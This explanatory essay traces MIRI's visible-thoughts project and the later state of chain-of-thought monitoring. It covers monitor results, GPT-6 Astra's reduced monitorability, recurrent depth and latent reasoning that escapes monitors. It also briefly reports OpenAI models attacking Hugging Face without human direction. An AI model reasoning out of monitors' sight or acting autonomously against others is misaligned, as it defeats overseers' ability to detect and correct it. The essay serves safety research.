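A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the innocent ones.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability, which was reassuring because that training rewards results rather than readable thoughts. Monitors did badly on a test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please the user.

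OpenAI also tried asking a model afterwards whether it had done anything "sketchy". The reasoning the model wrote before replying helped the monitor more than the reply did. Reasoning hidden from the user can thus contain information missing from the output.

Readable reasoning has also helped outside the laboratory. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. This is perhaps the clearest case so far of written thoughts making models easier to understand, as MIRI hoped, although they did not prevent the attack.

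### Signs of decline

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was less monitorable than that of earlier models. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) said that monitors still work reliably when they also see the model's actions. But OpenAI warned that further declines of this size would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many forms of misbehaviour.

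One reason is that Astra writes less, which gives a monitor less to read. It can also do more without writing at all. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could complete mathematics tasks that would take a person up to about 30 minutes. Mowshowitz would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on the model's general abilities. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

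The trend may be hard to stop, because it seems to follow from making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average log loss, which MIRI's training would have minimised. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), published in December, gathered further evidence of the same link. Developers have always tried to lower perplexity, and on this evidence every success reduces what a model needs to write down.

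Training a model against undesirable thoughts can also make its thoughts less informative. Google observed this in a small training run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the finding in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

### Recurrent depth

Changes to model design are a separate threat. Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used "recurrent depth". Such a model sends its intermediate results through some of its layers again before it chooses the next word. A 100-layer model that repeats 50 layers once can take 150 steps between words instead of 100. It gets some of the benefit of a larger model without the extra parameters, but more of its reasoning is latent, meaning it happens in the model's internal numbers and never becomes text.

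Many safety researchers were alarmed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, feared that repetition would gradually increase until models reasoned almost entirely without text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was himself an author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

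Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) noted in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. Some critics softened their view after Pachocki's reply. Recurrence with only a few repetitions is also similar to adding layers, which developers have done for years without much protest.

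OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline in monitorability to greater capability rather than recurrent depth. Raschka largely agrees in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). He argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer notes. Mowshowitz is less convinced, because the drop was larger than expected from earlier trends.

The reassurance about depth also depends on how a transformer reuses the intermediate results that it stores for each word and consults when processing later words. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises the possibility that a model with repeated layers could feed late results from one word into an early pass over the next. The chain of unwritten steps could then grow with the length of the text, even if the model repeated its layers only a few times per word. Pachocki's figure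 suggests that Astra does not work this way, but outsiders can't check without details of the design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* therefore proposes a standard way to measure the chain of unwritten steps, so that companies can report its length.

There is some evidence that further training can partly restore the monitorability that models lose in earlier training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final stage of training that rewards a model when its thoughts carry information about its own output. This reward is close to MIRI's first sign of success, that a reader of the thoughts can predict the story. The added stage improved monitorability in three models whose thoughts had become less informative through earlier training. In models without that damage, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the thoughts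 more relevant to the final answer.

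## What have commentators said about whether MIRI saw this coming?

Few people have discussed this question directly, and most of those who have did so in short forum comments. Saying that MIRI saw this coming could mean that MIRI had the idea first, forecast the trend, or influenced what followed. Other people had the basic idea before MIRI. MIRI foresaw part of what happened, but not its scale, and its project seems to have had no influence on the methods AI companies now use.

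### Who had the idea first?

Players of AI Dungeon, the game MIRI used as its model, discovered the benefits of step-by-step reasoning more than a year before MIRI's announcement. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2021), in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to July 2020. Early users of GPT-3 found that it failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, but could often get it right when they set up a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the problem one step at a time. Some players shared their results on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

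Gwern explains the improvement with a simple calculation. If a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *P*, it gets the whole problem right with probability *P*ⁿ. For a five-step problem, a *P* of 0.9 gives about 59%, and a *P* of 0.99 gives about 95%. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, and a small improvement per step becomes a large one overall.

Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026) dates the 4chan posts to late 2020, but July seems more likely because Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* includes posts dated 17 July. Alex Reisner argued in The Atlantic in April 2026 that the AI industry was "just copying a trick" invented by gamers. That goes too far, because the players had found a way to prompt a model, and reasoning models also depend on training that no player could have carried out. Gwern adds that EleutherAI and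 several academic groups later rediscovered the trick.

Other early examples were even closer to MIRI's plan. The directory lists a 2020 post by a user called blixt, who found it helpful to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses. MIRI later used parentheses for a dungeon master's thoughts about the story. Also in 2020, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, described using AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers. The author got GPT-3 to suggest a method, then had one copy pick out the first number while another kept a running total. This process was slow and struggled with large sums, and the author called the idea unoriginal.

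Training on written reasoning was even older. The directory includes a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues on teaching a program to solve and explain algebra problems by writing out its reasoning. It also includes a 2021 paper on prompting by Reynolds and McDonell, and MIRI's announcement.

MIRI did not claim to be first, and gave "others publishing related explorations and results" as one reason for making its project public. The EleutherAI commenter who offered to help with training had co-written one of the works MIRI linked to. MIRI also credited the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jan Leike with proposals that rely on AI systems having thoughts people can understand.

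Readers of the announcement pointed out more related work. One asked how the project differed from that of Ought, a research organisation that also wanted AI to predict the thoughts people have while solving a task. This reader thought Ought had a more detailed plan for making the thoughts help solve the task, for instance by breaking a problem into smaller ones. Another reader, apparently from Anthropic, was on a team that had tried a cheaper way to ask a model what it was "thinking". The team inserted information such as book titles and web addresses at random points in the training text. It could then stop a model anywhere and ask, for example, whether the text was more likely to come from the New York Times or from 4chan. This worked to some extent, and better in larger models, but the results were not striking enough for the team to pursue.

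What seems to have been new in MIRI's plan was the combination of hand-written thoughts, fiction and the editing test.

### Did MIRI forecast the trend?

The most direct praise for MIRI's foresight came from a reader who commented on the announcement in late 2024. The reader wrote that three years later there really were models with visible thoughts, including DeepSeek's, QwQ (from Alibaba) and o1-preview, which partly hid its thoughts from users. The reader quoted Soares's statement that training on thought-annotated runs might plausibly improve capabilities, and added, "Good call!" But the reader doubted that the new models had come from training on synthetic texts annotated with thoughts.

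That doubt was only partly justified. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without annotated examples, but the finished R1 also trained on a large set of reasoning written by a model. Gwern wrote that training on datasets generated through inner monologue had become standard by 2023 and had made models much more capable. Training on written thoughts was therefore useful, as Soares had suggested, but models wrote most of the thoughts.

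The praise for Soares also needs some qualification. MIRI described the plausible gains as "relatively modest". Soares's examples were all about storytelling: a more coherent plot, better-sustained tension and a more consistent fictional world. He mentioned neither mathematics nor programming, where the later gains were largest. This may partly explain why those gains were bigger than MIRI expected. In Gwern's model, one wrong step ruins a calculation, so making each step more reliable helps a lot, whereas a story can survive a weak sentence.

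Soares came closest to predicting a general method when he wrote that, if the project succeeded, "the idiom might generalize further". He added that it would have to generalize further to help align artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), but he did not say how likely it was to do so.

The timing also makes the forecast less impressive. Gwern says that nobody predicted the benefits of inner monologue and that users found them by experiment after GPT-3's release. That was 16 months before MIRI's announcement, so there was already evidence that written steps could help a model. It was harder to predict how much they would help, and MIRI underestimated this.

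MIRI's own decisions suggest the same. If Soares had expected written thoughts to become a main route to more capable AI, MIRI would have had a strong reason to stay quiet for longer, because its policy was to try such projects in private first. Offering $1.2 million for a dataset would also have made less sense if MIRI had expected AI companies to produce readable thoughts for their own reasons, though this point is weaker because Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to "rush ahead" and gather evidence early.

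Some readers came closer to anticipating what happened next. One suggested testing MIRI's idea on mathematics before paying anyone to write thousands of pages. Programs such as WolframAlpha can already show every step of differentiating a polynomial, so a computer could produce as many worked explanations as the experiment needed. The reader recommended starting with a very simple task, such as long division. Nye and colleagues used almost the same method in their scratchpad paper.

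Another reader said people were already having GPT-3 reflect or talk to itself and then using only the final result. Someone else linked to the scratchpad paper and noted that it reported both intermediate steps and a gain in capability. Later, a reader posted the chain-of-thought paper by Wei and colleagues as relevant to the project. Anyone following the discussion could have seen cheaper alternatives to hand-written thoughts early on, although these readers did not predict reasoning models either.

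When MIRI closed the project, it did not claim to have been right. In *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) described the project only as a fairly promising idea from an organisation whose leaders were pessimistic about solving alignment in time.

### Was readable reasoning a stroke of luck?

Later accounts often treat readable reasoning as an accident. An interpretability researcher who attended a workshop on monitoring chains of thought in July 2026 reported a general consensus that being able to monitor them was "a stroke of luck". Researchers had developed chains of thought mainly to make models better at hard tasks.

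Andresen calls the outcome "cosmically lucky". He argues that for years models became harder to understand as they became more capable, because developers improved them by making them larger. Chain of thought made it possible to improve a model by letting it think for longer. The extra thinking appeared as text, so developers got a view of the model's reasoning as a side effect.

MIRI had deliberately tried to get that view of models' thoughts. The outcome can still be called lucky because AI companies turned out to have a commercial reason to make models write their thoughts. MIRI expected only modest gains in capability, so it planned to pay for the thoughts itself. If the gains had been modest, its method might have worked technically and still given companies little reason to adopt it.

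The same commercial interest makes readable reasoning vulnerable. The workshop participant argued that chains of thought have survived because they improve performance, and that companies would probably choose capability over transparency if the two conflicted. The participant therefore wanted better tools for examining what happens inside a model, and considered it a dead end to rely on future models to write complete and accurate reasoning. MIRI had also supported work on models' internals. In the same announcement, it wrote that research like Olah's Circuits programme deserved all the money it could use productively.

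### Did the project influence what followed?

MIRI's announcement can't have had any real influence on two of the earliest papers, because Cobbe and colleagues published before it and the scratchpad paper appeared too soon after it. Wei and colleagues published two months after the announcement, so it could have influenced their work, but their method and aim differed from MIRI's. DeepSeek deliberately avoided human reasoning at first, which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach.

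MIRI's project has received more recognition among people who work on AI safety. After OpenAI released o1, a LessWrong user argued that researchers were badly neglecting faithful chain of thought. The user thought people would not lose control of a model if each single step of its computation were fairly unintelligent and all its advanced reasoning appeared in honest, readable text. Another user replied with a list of earlier writing on related ideas, including MIRI's project, which seems to be the oldest item, and Lanham's 2022 proposal for overseeing models through their written reasoning. This second user remembered the project as a forerunner, but the list doesn't show that the later authors got their ideas from it.

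An earlier forum comment compared the project with the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) work on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to report what it really knows. ARC wanted a method that would work even if the system understood the world in a completely alien way. The commenter thought MIRI doubted this was possible and so wanted to encourage AI that thinks more like people and is easier to question. AI development moved some way in that direction when companies began training models to reason in human language, but they did so for their own reasons.

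### Would more publicity have sped up AI?

A dispute in early 2023 bears on whether MIRI was right to begin in secret. In a LessWrong post, writers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued that progress had slowed "drastically" because chain of thought took a few years to become known beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon. Once it did, AI developers used it to train better models. These attracted more investment, and an earlier investment has more time to grow. At 20% a year, for instance, an extra $2 billion would become about $12.4 billion after ten years.

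One critic replied that the delay had made almost no difference. The critic did not believe that GSM8K took the idea from AI Dungeon, since asking a model to show its working is an obvious thing to try in mathematics. The critic said that researchers at the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and that it became popular when models became good enough to use it.

Another critic objected to the argument about compounding. Suppose that capability grows exponentially, so that after time *t* it equals *C*₀e^(*kt*), where *C*₀ is its starting level and *k* its growth rate. A discovery that multiplies capability by *m* brings every later milestone forward by

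ln(*m*) / *k*

A discovery saves the same amount of time whether it comes early or late. If capability doubles every year and a discovery improves it by 10%, every milestone arrives about 50 days sooner, even as the absolute gain in capability grows over time. Conjecture's writers replied that they had meant their graph only as an illustration, and that people often underestimate the long-term effects of small advances.

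The dates partly support each side. GPT-3 was already good enough in July 2020 for players to benefit from step-by-step prompting, yet Wei and colleagues did not publish until January 2022. The quality of the models therefore cannot fully explain the delay, but it lasted about 18 months rather than a few years. Several groups had also reached similar ideas by then, so silence from any one of them probably would not have delayed the field for long.

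If Conjecture was right, MIRI had good reason to start in private. But MIRI began its private attempt in mid-2021, about a year after the players' discovery, and Gwern says GPT-3 enthusiasts had already discussed that discovery widely. MIRI could keep its plan for a dataset secret, but the underlying idea was already public. If the critics were right, the private phase protected very little and delayed the project by several months when the field was about to overtake MIRI's plan.
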